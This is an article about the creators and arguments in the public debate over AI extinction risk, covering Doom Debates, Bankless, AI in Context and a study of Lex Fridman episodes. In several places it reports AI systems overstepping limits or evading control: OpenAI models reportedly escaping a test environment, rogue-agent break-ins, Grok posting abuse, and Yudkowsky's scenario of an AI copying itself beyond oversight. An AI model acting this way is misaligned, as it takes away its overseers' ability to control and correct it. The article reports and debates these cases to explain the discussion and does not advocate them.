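# Independent podcasts, video channels and commentators in the public debate about AI risk

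## Who are these creators, and how did they take up AI risk?

Since about 2023, much of the public argument over whether advanced AI could kill or disempower humanity has taken place on podcasts, YouTube channels and short-video accounts. The people who run them include software founders, science educators, a former television reporter, comedians and investors. Some expect a catastrophe, others think the idea is silly or promote AI for a living, and many just let their guests talk.

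A well-known early case is Bankless' *We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, a podcast episode released on 20 February 2023. Bankless covers cryptocurrency, and its hosts, Ryan Sean Adams and David Hoffman, had never done an episode on AI. ChatGPT was less than three months old, and they wanted someone to explain what it meant. Their guest, Yudkowsky, works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI from killing people. He told them that ChatGPT itself was not smart enough to be dangerous. But he thought a later system that outdid people at everything, including building AI, would kill everyone, and he saw little that anyone could do about it. The hosts abandoned their agenda partway through. In a warning at the start of the episode, Adams admitted that he did not know enough to disagree, and compared himself to a patient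 whose doctor has just told him that his illness is terminal.

### The argument and the doubts

The argument that superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, will cause human extinction has stayed much the same from one show to the next. Liron Shapira, in *Talking AI Doom with Dr. Claire Berlinski & Friends*, broke it into five points for the readers of Berlinski's newsletter. He argues that humans keep tigers in zoos because the human brain can pick an outcome and work backwards to the actions that produce it, and that there is no reason to think a three-pound organ running on twenty watts is the best possible machine for that job. Engineers will probably build something better soon, and people will then lose control of it. Technology normally becomes safe because its makers fix it after each failure, but a system that can outmanoeuvre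 its makers would stop them from fixing it after the first serious failure.

The claim that humans would lose control of AI rests on the alignment problem, which is that nobody has a reliable way to make a very capable AI system pursue the aims its makers intend. On Bankless, Yudkowsky compared a superintelligence to a chess engine. A human player who thinks he has found a better move than the engine's is mistaken, and a superintelligence would have that advantage over all of humanity in every field at once. That includes AI research, so each system could build a stronger successor. Shapira thinks that obedient AI would not save anyone either. If every user commands something like an overpowered genie, the users' wishes will conflict, and eventually one genie will improve itself so far that nobody can counter its master's last command.

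Listeners at Berlinski's session raised several of the standard doubts. One said language models match patterns and lack critical parts of intelligence. Another argued that people dominate tigers because they have cooperated for thousands of years, and that a naked person alone in a tiger's cage does badly however intelligent he is. A clever machine on its own, he reasoned, might therefore gain less power than the zoo comparison suggests. A third guessed that superintelligence was fifty years away, not five. Someone else agreed that control was impossible but thought developers could still align a system by working on it repeatedly as it grew, a position he attributed to the futurist Ray Kurzweil. The economist Robin Hanson gave a fuller answer in Bankless' *Eliezer is Wrong. We’re NOT Going to Die with Robin Hanson*, where he examined Yudkowsky's assumptions about an AI that improves itself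 and discussed a future with many AIs.

Other critics object to the emphasis on extinction. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepts that AI already does harm and carries real risks, but in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) he argues that constant attention to the end of the world has made matters worse. Critics also commonly suspect the motives behind such warnings. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that a warning of extinction can double as an advertisement for the technology's power. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reported in April 2026 that most experts see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the species. The article gave no figures, and it appeared three months before OpenAI models reportedly escaped a test environment in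 July 2026.

Much of this depends on whether one system could quickly become far more capable than people, and whether engineers could try again after a bad failure. Anyone who expects gradual progress among many competing systems, with accidents small enough to learn from, has no reason to accept the last step of Shapira's argument, which his conclusion requires.

Speakers often summarize their position with P(doom), their stated probability that AI will cause extinction or a comparable catastrophe, though a single number leaves out a good deal. In February 2026 Shapira gave a talk to a group of video makers, which he published as *Why I Started Doom Debates*, and most participants stated a figure. His own was about 50 percent over roughly twenty years, and he thought anything from 10 to 90 percent would do. Several of the video makers said 10 to 20 percent. One said 80 percent, on the condition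 that somebody builds superintelligence. Another, who had been making online content since he was twelve, had never thought about the question enough to have a figure.

### Who counts as independent

An independent creator is a person or small team publishing commentary, interviews or explainers under their own name or brand, outside a news organisation's editorial control. Independent here means only that the creator has the final say over what is published. Funding and ties to a cause or company with a stake in the debate are separate questions, since a show can easily be independent in one of these respects but not another.

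The YouTube channel AI in Context, for instance, meets the definition because no newsroom oversees it. But it belongs to 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that encourages people to pursue careers working on problems such as AI risk. 80,000 Hours pays for the videos and wants viewers to share its concern.

Shapira hosts his own show, Doom Debates, and no editor or employer can overrule him. He has drawn no income from it. *Would You Consider Supporting Doom Debates?* lists more than $200,000 in donations from viewers, $150,000 of it from one person, and about $5,000 a year in advertising revenue. Shapira is openly an advocate, and the show's declared mission is to lower P(doom) by making the danger a normal subject of debate. His producer previously ran social media growth for ControlAI, a British nonprofit that campaigns on extinction risk.

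Commercial interviewers such as Bankless are a different case. Its hosts, Adams and Hoffman, answer to no editor, had no AI cause to promote, and make their living from an audience interested in cryptocurrency. Paying subscribers got a private debrief on the Yudkowsky interview, and Bankless (2023) issued a set of 100 digital collectibles based on it, with 10 percent of the proceeds going to MIRI, Yudkowsky's employer. This tie to his cause was small, but it meant that both the hosts and MIRI stood to gain if the interview proved memorable.

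Hard Fork, the technology podcast of *The New York Times*, falls outside the definition because the newspaper publishes it and can overrule its two hosts, although they joke and speculate much as independent podcasters do. The magazine Quillette is harder to classify. Its founder, Claire Lehmann, is the interviewer in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 2026), and she has no editor above her who could overrule her. It is reasonable to count this as a news organisation's podcast, but in practice she has about as much freedom as Shapira.

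A show that starts out independent can also end up with a host who works for an advocacy group. John Sherman started the podcast For Humanity on his own, and about eighteen months later the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit that works to reduce extinction risk, hired him as its director of public engagement.

### Six kinds of show

Creators who deal with AI risk fall into roughly six groups, with plenty of overlap.

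Specialist debate shows cover only AI risk. On Doom Debates, the main example, Shapira invites guests whose P(doom) is lower than his and tries to change their minds. For Humanity also covers only AI risk but is aimed at people with no technical background, as an early episode with a panel of mothers suggests.

Expert interview shows, such as the Dwarkesh Podcast and Bankless when it covers AI, talk to a researcher or executive for several hours. Sceptics do well in this format, since a host who interviews Yudkowsky can interview a sceptic like Hanson a few weeks later. The most prominent pro-AI voices come from technology investment. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that David Sacks, a co-host of the investors' podcast All-In and a former White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, has blamed consumers' dislike of AI on what he called the "Doomer Industrial Complex".

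Explainer channels publish scripted videos. Robert Miles, a British science communicator, teaches the technical ideas behind alignment on his own channel. Drew Spartz's channel Species, which has more than 300,000 subscribers, has moved towards stories about how a superhuman AI might take over. The Flares, a French-language channel, covers similar topics.

Large general-interest shows, such as Joe Rogan's podcast and the personal YouTube channel of science educator Hank Green, cover AI among many other topics. Green has interviewed both critics of AI companies' hype and people who fear extinction. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he leaned towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill everyone, then added that the technology was very weird.

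Creators of short clips mostly come to AI risk through more everyday topics. Catherine Goetze, who posts on TikTok as @askcatgpt, gives tips on using AI. Janet Oganah, a former lawyer who posts as JatGPT, talks about jobs. At Shapira's talk, she described her plan as taking viewers "from the tactical to the existential". A book reviewer at the same talk said she had been slipping the subject of AI into videos for an audience hostile to it.

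The rest are writers, some of whom also publish audio. Berlinski, a journalist with a doctorate in international relations, publishes recordings and a weekly live discussion alongside her newsletter, The Cosmopolitan Globalist. Marcus writes a newsletter from the sceptical side and also appears as a guest on Doom Debates.

Such crossovers are common. Shapira lists appearances with the television psychologist Dr. Phil and the streamer Destiny, and on Steve Bannon's War Room, the astronomy channel Universe Today and the channel Prepper News. So a listener who hears the extinction argument on four unrelated shows may have heard it from the same few people.

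### From Computerphile to Joe Rogan

Miles was explaining AI safety years before ChatGPT. He first became known through Computerphile, a YouTube channel on computer science, and then opened his own, where he made a series explaining the research paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* to people with little technical knowledge. He wanted to explain research that few outsiders could follow, and was not prompted by anything in the news. When organisers in Cambridge invited him to launch a series of meetups, their notice, the University of Cambridge's *Engineering Safe AI*, described AI safety research as a small but growing field. He also helped MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute communicate their work, according to Clearer Thinking, a podcast that interviewed him.

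ChatGPT's release in November 2022 led hosts who had never covered AI risk to take it up. The Bankless interview followed in February 2023, and Hanson's reply appeared on the podcast eight numbered episodes later. In March OpenAI released GPT-4, and within days Miles was back on Computerphile warning about an arms race between developers. Two years later, Lethal Intelligence's *Curb your AI safety* revived that video as a prediction that had come true. Also in March 2023, *Time* magazine published an article in which Yudkowsky called for a halt to AI development. Lex Fridman, who hosts one of the largest technology interview podcasts, and Dwarkesh Patel both interviewed Yudkowsky that spring. Patel's interview, *Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023), came out on 6 April, ran for just over four hours and began with the *Time* article. Patel spent most of it proposing reasons why AI might not kill everyone.

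The *Time* article also led Sherman to start a new show, For Humanity. He had won a Peabody Award as a television reporter and was running a company called Storyfarm when he read the article. Brockel Press (2023), a friend's blog, quotes him as saying that this one article changed his outlook on the future more than he had thought possible. The blog announced For Humanity on 1 November 2023 as a weekly show, which is consistent with the release of its seventh episode, "Moms Talk AI Extinction Risk", on 14 December.

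Doom Debates began in mid-2024 and grew out of Shapira's debates in Twitter's live audio rooms with self-described accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible. One opponent was George Hotz, a well-known hacker who founded a self-driving software company. Yudkowsky had debated Hotz a couple of weeks earlier, and some listeners told Shapira that he had done better than Yudkowsky. Shapira took this as a sign that he should debate regularly. He says he also likes the attention.

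In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a *New York Times* bestseller. They promoted it heavily on podcasts, including Sam Harris's Making Sense, and one of them gave an unsponsored interview on Green's channel. The interviews of 2023 had followed product releases, but this publicity was planned around the book, and the authors could give each host a finished version of their argument. Shapira calls the book the canonical reference and told Berlinski's readers that everything he was about to say came from it.

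The largest wave started when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X on Tuesday 8 September 2026 that he was leaving Anthropic. Welch (2026), in *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'*, reports his claim that AI developers sincerely think their work could wipe out humanity before the decade ends. The post passed 150 million views within two days, according to Constantin (2026), in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*. View counts on X are a poor measure of how many people read a post through, but earlier resignation posts drew far fewer. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, puts Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 at 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 at about 1 million.

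Coxon's argument was not new, as Lichtenberg points out, so its reach needs another explanation. It spread partly because people inside the AI industry confirmed it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 percent. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected nine such statements, with some scorn for people who had waited so long to speak up about something they were building. Coxon could also answer the suspicion that such warnings are marketing, because he had left the company two months before his shares would have vested. It also helped that in July, after the reported escape of the two OpenAI models, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had asked the US government to support ways of pacing development.

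Television picked up the story first, and Coxon was on CNN with Anderson Cooper by Wednesday night. Public radio followed with WNYC's *How Extinction Entered the AI Debate* on 18 September, and by the end of the month Joe Rogan was discussing AI with fellow comedian Sam Morril. *Controversial Podcaster Joe Rogan Issues Terrifying Warning About Future of AI* (West, 2026), a report for a celebrity gossip site, quotes Rogan as saying "I think we're in trouble". He invoked *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*, and said that AIs were already breaking into websites and might take over the power grid next. Rogan feared losing control of AI but described none of Shapira's five steps, and the break-ins seem to have impressed him at least as much as any theory about superintelligence.

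The sceptics responded about as quickly. On 10 September Marcus published his reply to Cooper, in which he also defended Coxon against false claims about his career. A Pentagon official dismissed the warning the same week. On 8 October Lehmann released her conversation with Kaplan, a veteran of the AI industry, about what the rogue-agent incidents did and did not show. The psychologist Steven Pinker was still arguing the sceptical side in late November. His *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) separates work on AI safety from predictions of AI doom.

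## How do long interviews and debates handle the question of extinction?

A debate on Doom Debates can last two hours, and Shapira spends most of it finding out what his guest thinks. In mid-2025 he told Eneasz and Steven, the hosts of another podcast, that he can't argue against a position until he has established what it is, and that by then the time has nearly run out. He estimates that more than half of what he says on air restates the guest's view, often with a hypothetical case to see whether the guest still agrees.

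The claim that AI will kill everyone depends on several others, about when very capable systems will arrive and whether anyone could control them, and a sceptic may reject only one of these. Long interviews and debates have time to examine each claim, which short items do not. A host can ask for definitions and go back to a premise that the guest skipped, and guests can correct the host. In June 2026 Shapira (2026) debated audience members at LessOnline, a conference in Berkeley, on whether "godlike" superintelligence is coming soon. One of them asked what the words meant. Shapira said "soon" meant within ten years, though 2050 would still be pretty soon, and "godlike" meant as startling as the society of 2046 would be to someone from the year zero. The questioner doubted that this could happen in ten years and was less sure about twenty. Shapira concluded that they agreed it would probably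 happen within twenty, but the questioner objected that "uncertain" was the right word.

Even in a long conversation, nobody checks a fact unless one of the speakers happens to know it. At the same session, a man named Igor suggested that training such a system might take more electricity than the Earth can supply. Shapira replied that the human brain runs on twenty watts, and asked whether the trend in intelligence per unit of power didn't point to rapid improvement. Igor said they would have to see the numbers, then guessed that it wouldn't happen until 2032. Shapira answered that 2032 was soon, and the audience voted to move on without anyone producing the numbers.

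A host can respond to a claim after the interview is over. Shapira makes reaction episodes about things people say on other shows, including one on Pinker, whose interviewer he thought hadn't pushed back at all. But the person he criticises isn't there to answer, and people who heard the original interview may never hear the reply.

### The Doom Train

The declared aims of Doom Debates are to make people aware of extinction risk and to raise the standard of argument about it. Shapira told the video makers in February 2026 that he wants a forum prominent enough that AI executives can't comfortably ignore an invitation. He had already challenged Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic on Twitter, and neither replied. His two aims are in tension because he campaigns for one side of an argument that he also chairs.

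He usually asks guests for their P(doom) early on, after a theme song in which robots sing the question. He then tries to find out where the number comes from by going through a list he calls the Doom Train. Each stop is a reason to think that AI won't kill everyone, and a guest who accepts one gets off there. A guest who rejects them all should have a high P(doom).

There are eleven stops, each an objection a guest may raise to predictions of doom. The first three are that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people in all areas, isn't coming soon, that AI can't go far beyond human intelligence, and that it won't be a physical threat. The next four are that intelligence brings moral goodness, that developers have a safe process, that capabilities will rise at a manageable pace, and that AI won't try to conquer the universe. The last four are that researchers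 can solve alignment, that peace will follow once they do, that even an unaligned superintelligence would spare people, and that predicting doom is bad reasoning.

The list is useful because people who reject the conclusion often disagree about why. By Shapira's account, Hanson gets off at the first stop, since he can imagine another century without superintelligence. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, stays on until near the end and says that alignment is a hard engineering problem that people will solve. Both men would give a low P(doom), but evidence that superintelligence was close would trouble Hanson much more than LeCun.

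In *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*, Shapira goes through the full series of reasons to doubt AI doom with Liam Robins, a mathematics student at George Washington University. Robins started with a P(doom) of 3 percent. He gave a 15 percent chance that AGI wasn't coming soon and a 1 percent chance that AI can't far exceed human intelligence. Their first major disagreement was over whether intelligence leads to moral goodness, which Robins put at 30 percent and Shapira at 2 percent.

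Robins argued that human morality has become more universal as people have grown more sophisticated, so a far more intelligent mind might discover moral truths. Shapira asked how a moral truth could physically affect a brain, and pointed out that some very clever people are psychopaths. Robins replied that most of the cleverest people are decent. Shapira thought evolution could explain that, because cooperation benefits people who depend on one another, and a powerful AI wouldn't depend on anyone. Robins said he might lower his estimate to 15 or 20 percent, but would first want to hear from somebody who believed the opposite.

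Robins's answers to the stops implied a risk of about 38 percent. He had cut this to 3 percent because past predictions of doom have failed, successful forecasters think the danger is small, and AI developers and government officials seem unconcerned. Shapira spent much of the next 15 minutes attacking the last reason, and Robins ended on 8 percent. His final figure therefore depended much more on how far he trusted other people's judgement than on his answer at any single stop.

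As Shapira told his viewers, the arithmetic is also unreliable. Multiplying the chances of staying aboard works only if each answer takes account of the ones before it. Someone who expects slow progress, for instance, has a reason to be more hopeful about alignment too. Shapira guessed that an AI doing the job properly would use something like 11,000 stops. Eneasz, speaking as a listener, said he was starting to get "train fatigue" and would rather hear a guest's one or two biggest objections in depth. Shapira agreed that he could find those out before recording.

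### One claim and four challengers

The LessOnline debate copied the format of *Surrounded*, a series by the video company Jubilee in which one person argues with a circle of opponents. Shapira defended three claims for about fifteen minutes each: that godlike superintelligence is coming soon, that nobody will align the first such systems, and that "even with aligned superintelligence, the equilibrium is lethal". Challengers came up one at a time, and each had to leave when half the audience raised flags.

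In the argument over the lethal equilibrium, Shapira used "aligned" to mean that a system does what its owner wants. He repeated his argument about competing genies, but this time he compared their owners to dozens of nuclear states racing to arm, none of which can count the others' warheads. In this comparison, one state is about to finish a missile shield, so its rivals have a last chance to attack. He didn't think humans would survive that.

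The opening challenger answered that large institutions would keep most of the power and tend to be more stable than small groups, so rogue systems might kill a great many people without killing everyone. Shapira allowed two exceptions, though he expected neither. One was a "singleton", a single system so far ahead that it can stop all the others. The other was a group of systems intelligent enough to foresee a ruinous war and negotiate instead.

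William, who spoke next, built on the idea of a singleton. He said the leading laboratories were perhaps a month ahead of the next group, so a godlike system aligned with its makers would see the coming conflict as clearly as Shapira did and have a month to prevent it. Shapira conceded that he tended to expect a fast "foom", slang for an AI improving itself at runaway speed, and that things would look good if that AI was aligned. He added that he didn't think alignment was likely, although his claim had assumed it.

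Ishan then asked how terrorists, or ordinary people, would get hold of such a system. Current AI needs enormous data centres, and he saw no reason for a leading laboratory to give its secrets away. He accepted that somebody would press the button if everyone on Earth had one. Shapira said that Ishan was rejecting the premise rather than the claim.

Marius, the last challenger, said this premise was the problem. The claim on the screen mentioned aligned superintelligence but didn't specify how many people would have it. When Marius asked for a number, Shapira suggested five or more, possibly 5,000. Marius told him he couldn't assume what made his case easier. He asked whether the most likely outcome was that one institution would pull ahead, since self-improvement should widen any lead. "I haven't thought about it," Shapira answered. "I could go either way." Shapira thought a one-month lead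 wouldn't be safe enough, since rivals might still sabotage a system that had begun to improve itself.

The parties disagree about how large the leader's advantage will be when self-improvement takes off. Shapira's overall case doesn't depend on his being right about this. He offers the lethal equilibrium argument to people who think alignment will work, and he doesn't need it if nobody can align the first superintelligence. But those people heard no good reason to expect many rival superintelligences, and a fast foom, which Shapira himself expects, would make them less likely.

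Four people needed nearly fifteen minutes to reach this point, because each turn lasted only about two to four minutes. A single opponent who could keep following up might have reached it sooner. Both sides were also guessing at the current gap between laboratories, and Shapira said he had little inside information.

### Changing minds on air

In mid-2025 Shapira said of his debates, "I never changed the guest's mind", and then mentioned one exception in an episode that hadn't come out yet. Guests usually didn't move at all, but that one had gone up five percentage points, which matches Robins.

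On 5 December 2025, Doom Debates released *Nobel Prizewinner SWAYED by My AI Doom Argument* (2025), an episode with Michael Levitt, a Stanford biologist who won the 2013 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. According to the episode's description, he arrived as an optimist, admitted that he hadn't thought of Shapira's counterarguments, and changed his beliefs during the conversation. The description calls this extremely rare, which matches what Shapira had said a few months earlier. It gives no figure for Levitt's view before or after, and "swayed" is the host's word. A change of view by someone new to the arguments is also weaker evidence for them than one by an opponent who already knows them well. Levitt was still enthusiastic about AI as a research tool when he spoke to Grove (2026) in July 2026 for *Could an AI ever win a Nobel prize?*, though that is compatible with worrying about extinction.

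Other changes of mind happened before the recording. The economics writer Noah Smith had already sharply revised his P(doom) when Shapira had him back to explain the change. Robins had cut his estimate of the chance that AI will be aligned by default from 40 percent to 15 percent after reading an Anthropic paper about models that misbehaved in tests. No argument on the Doom Train changed his views as much.

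Shapira, the host, changes his mind too. He says he adjusted his position because of Quintin Pope, a researcher who argued in October 2023 that alignment was more or less solved, though Shapira still expects doom. Another guest, David Duvenaud, persuaded him to take job losses more seriously. Shapira used to assume that a basic income would deal with unemployment. He now worries that people whose labour has no value will gradually lose their power over institutions, even if no AI ever attacks them.

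Eneasz wouldn't expect much from a single conversation. He once believed in God and debated atheists, and it took him months to accept their view. He thought the public debates of that period were a kind of sport for the audience, and that they changed the audience's views but not the debaters'. This is one man's recollection, and only controlled experiments can show how a debate affects its listeners.

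### What Lex Fridman's guests disagree about

Doom Debates selects for people willing to argue with Shapira. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) gives a broader picture by analysing 491 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast released between April 2018 and March 2026. Fridman's interviews typically last two to three hours and return to similar themes with different guests.

Two language models separately summarised what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI, leaving out Fridman's remarks, and a third model combined their summaries. The same three models then broke each summary into conclusions and the premises behind them. They sorted the premises into present or past facts, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, value judgements and definitions. If an argument needed a premise that the guest hadn't stated, the models supplied it and marked it as implicit. The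 364 guest appearances yielded 1,943 conclusions, of which 209 were about extinction risk: 106 pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral.

The models paired every optimistic conclusion about extinction with every pessimistic one by a different speaker, producing 9,182 pairs. They classified the conclusions in 82 percent of the pairs as incompatible. They then searched those pairs for conflicting premises and separated the independent conflicts, which Koçak and colleagues call roots, from those that would disappear if the speakers resolved another conflict.

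| Type of premise | Share of premises used | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present or past fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value judgement | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Causal claims and forecasts account for about two thirds of the root disagreements over extinction. Guests talk about facts and values a great deal but clash over them much less often than one would expect. LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible, for example, both regard extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether well-behaved systems could defeat rogue ones. LeCun also expects countermeasures to appear as they have for earlier technologies, while Yampolskiy says that extinction leaves no second chance.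 Shapira's case for doom depends on much the same points.

Koçak and colleagues conclude that people in the extinction debate disagree mainly about causes and predictions, not morals. The debate about jobs looks similar, and forecasts make up nearly half of its roots of disagreement. Values and definitions seemed to matter more in arguments about AI companions, but that sample was so small that the difference could be due to chance.

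The finding is plausible, and Koçak and colleagues cite a separate project with much the same result, in which opposing experts argued for months. The result also depends partly on the question. Hardly anybody is in favour of extinction, so a disagreement about whether it will happen has little to do with values. Values would probably matter more in a debate about how much risk is worth taking for the sake of new medicines.

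The study also has more technical limitations. Two doctoral students accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but they checked them against the summaries, not the original conversations. They also didn't check how the models later classified the disagreements. The method can compare a remark from 2018 with one from 2026 as if both speakers had seen the same technology. One host chose all the guests, many of them from the technology world. Koçak and colleagues don't try to judge whose premises are true.

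Even three-hour interviews with a patient interviewer often seem to leave part of the argument unstated. Across all AI topics, the models had to supply at least one missing premise for 76 percent of the conclusions. Guests left about two fifths of their value judgements and definitions unstated. Some of these may have been lost in the summaries.

### Friendly and adversarial hosts

Shapira started the show that became Doom Debates partly out of frustration with friendly interviewers. He describes listening to guests such as the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen dismiss the danger by saying AI is "just math", while the host nodded along.

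Two of Fridman's interviews show how opposing arguments can go unanswered in long interviews. Yudkowsky described how an AI being trained on internet-connected computers might find a security flaw, escape by copying itself to a place where nobody is watching, and improve itself there. In a later episode, Andreessen said that such arguments make no testable predictions and contradict themselves, since they involve an AI powerful enough to destroy the world yet prone to blindly following rules. The two positions are compared only in the study by Koçak and colleagues. An adversarial host could have read Yudkowsky's scenario to Andreessen and asked which step he thought was untestable. The dispute is also hard for the study to classify, because it is about what counts as evidence, and the study's five types of premise don't include a separate one for that.

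Friendly hosts have an advantage, since a guest who isn't under attack may be more forthcoming. Eneasz and Steven mostly shared Shapira's outlook, and he volunteered to them that he had wrongly predicted in 2023 that US unemployment would rise by at least two percentage points by mid-2025. He said he was doubling down and pushing the date back by two years. When Eneasz asked what would lower his P(doom), Shapira said he would have to think again if AI became better than the best humans at steering large projects and nothing terrible followed. If AGI simply failed to arrive, he would move his dates but still expect doom once it came. But when he told them that an AI could build a network of hijacked computers within hours, neither host asked how he knew.

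Interviews and debates probably work best when the host prepares like an opponent but isn't trying to win. Shapira came close to this before he debated Hanson. He read a lot of Hanson's work and rehearsed on air by arguing Hanson's side against someone else.

### Fluent speakers and single numbers

A common objection to debate is that it rewards whoever talks best. Listeners told Shapira he had done better than Yudkowsky against the same opponent while defending much the same position, which gives the objection some support. He also advises people to drop most of their hedging when they explain AI risk to outsiders, and he compares himself to a "camper", a video-game player who stays in one spot and shoots whoever walks past. He has debated enough to have heard most objections, while many of his guests are hearing his replies for the first time.

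He replies that he isn't trying to score points. He restates each guest's position until the guest accepts the wording, and he asks for the guest's "crux", the belief that would change the guest's mind if it proved false. The transcripts support this to a fair extent, and in Berkeley he repeatedly checked that he had understood a challenger.

But a debater can listen carefully and still offer no evidence. When Ishan first came up, on the claim that nobody will align the first superintelligence, he said that an untrained model has no wish to harm anyone and asked why training should produce one that hides such a wish. Shapira asked him to imagine the universe before life, when the spread of self-copying organisms would have sounded absurd, and said that superintelligent replicators were coming in the same way. Ishan replied that such a claim would have needed evidence then and still does.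 Shapira was explaining why he thought this demand unfair when the flags went up. His comparison was vivid, but he mentioned none of the experiments on misbehaving models, although such experiments had moved Robins a year earlier. The audience may not have been convinced, and when Ishan returned Shapira introduced him as the crowd favourite.

Critics of P(doom) say that the phrase cheapens the subject. Shapira responded by making it his show's slogan, but that doesn't address the more serious complaint that one number can stand for quite different beliefs. He addresses this better in conversation, by asking separately whether AI could kill everyone and whether it would if it could. His guest Justin Helps, who makes science videos, thought AI was still a long way from having that power, but put the chance that it would use it at about 95 percent. Someone who combined that figure with a one-in-ten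 chance of AI ever gaining the power would have a P(doom) of 9.5 percent, which sounds moderate. The word "doom" is also disputed. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist who signed a public statement on extinction risk, appeared on the show under the heading "We're Not Doomed, 'We're Screwed'".

Shapira has attached several dates to his own 50 percent estimate. In mid-2025 he gave it for 2040. The description of Doom Debates' *Eben Pagan (aka David DeAngelo) Interviews Liron* (2025), from that October, gives 2050, and in February 2026 he said roughly twenty years. Taken literally, the first two would mean that the 2040s carry no risk, which he surely doesn't believe. He says the number is rough, and he explained to Eneasz and Steven that it combines uncertainty about whether superintelligence will be built with uncertainty about what would happen if it were. If he knew superintelligence was coming,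 he would raise his figure to about 75 percent, and most of his hope lies in people pausing AI development or failing to build superintelligence.

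## How do scripted videos and short clips present AI risk?

Scriptwriters have weeks to check a claim or find a clearer example, which Shapira and his guests can't do during a debate. But nobody can interrupt a scripted video, so its writers choose which objections the audience hears. They also have to hold the attention of viewers who can click away.

AI in Context, the 80,000 Hours channel, is the best-documented case, because Chana Messinger, who heads the organisation's video programme, has published its costs and viewing figures. Its first long video, *We're not ready for superintelligence*, came out on 9 July 2025. In it, the presenter, Floyd (2025), retells AI 2027, a forecast in story form by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group. In the story, a fictional American company uses AI to speed up its AI research while racing a Chinese rival, and soon has systems far more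 capable than people. In one of the two endings, AI wipes out humanity. In the other, humans stay in charge, but a handful of them hold more power than anyone in history.

The channel's next long video covered a real event from July 2025, when Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began posting sexual harassment and Nazi abuse on X and calling itself MechaHitler.

### From topic to thumbnail

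*Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* (Messinger, 2025) says the team keeps a list of dozens of possible topics and looks for stories it can use to explain technical points. The Grok episode suited this approach well. A mistake in the chatbot's instructions had set off the abuse, and this gave Floyd a reason to explain how companies lose control of their systems and how competition affects their attitude to safety.

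Writing the script takes three to four weeks, which Messinger says is the main limit on how many videos the team can make. The script needs a structure and an emotional arc as well as correct facts. The writers were still rewriting the first two scripts at the last minute, and the team had to reshoot some scenes and record extra narration. Colleagues and outside volunteers comment on drafts, and technical advisers must approve each video before its release. The team picks these advisers itself, so the process is closer to asking knowledgeable colleagues for help than to independent review.

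Filming takes two or three days in a rented studio, with a professional crew and cinema cameras. The team wanted something like the explainers on the news site Vox, but its director, Phoebe Brooks, came from film and Floyd used to be an actor, and the result looked more like cinema. Messinger calls this a lucky accident. Editing then takes about a month, and a single round can produce more than 200 comments, ranging from complaints that a cut feels too fast to suggestions to reshoot a whole section. The AI 2027 video took about nine weeks in all, and the MechaHitler video about eleven.

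*How AI in Context approaches thumbnails* describes how the team makes dozens of thumbnails, the still pictures people see before they click, for every video. It makes most of them after the video's release because it can't predict which will do well. YouTube shows competing versions to different viewers, and somebody on the team checks the results almost continuously for the first few days. A test lasts about six hours, since the numbers often shift between the third and sixth hours and then settle. The team drops a thumbnail that is clearly failing without waiting for statistical significance. It usually changes titles separately so that it can tell what made the difference. Large text works well, graphs work surprisingly well, and Floyd's face helps only sometimes.

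A thumbnail wins these tests by getting people to watch. The tests don't measure whether it represents the video fairly, so the team has to judge that itself.

Many YouTube creators also bleep words like "kill" because they suspect that the site recommends violent material less. This could limit the reach of a channel about extinction. Messinger thinks the evidence is mixed. Her team once had enough votes for a YouTube leaderboard and didn't appear on it, but the views and comments on its videos looked normal.

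### Views, minutes and costs

Messinger had expected the AI 2027 video to get between 15,000 and 50,000 views. The table below shows her figures from late December 2025. The minutes per view and the last row are calculated from those figures.

| | AI 2027 | MechaHitler |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Watch hours | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Average retention | 29% | 35% |
| Minutes per view | 9.4 | 9.3 |
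| Direct costs | about $50,000 | about $64,000 |
| Total cost, with staff time | about $160,000 | about $174,000 |
| Published cost per hour watched | $0.11 | $0.39 |
| Total cost divided by hours | $0.11 | $0.42 |

Messinger and Floyd (2026), in *New Video*, reported in March that the AI 2027 video had passed 10 million views and MechaHitler 3 million.

The published cost per hour for MechaHitler is slightly lower than its total cost divided by the number of hours. Rounding doesn't explain the difference, since 39 cents an hour would imply a total nearer $163,000. The totals are rough in any case. They imply about $110,000 of staff time for each video, and Messinger assumed, without asking the staff again, that MechaHitler had taken the same 450 hours as AI 2027. Floyd had earlier valued the staff time on AI 2027 at about $75,000, which would reduce its total cost to $126,000 and its cost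 per hour to 9 cents.

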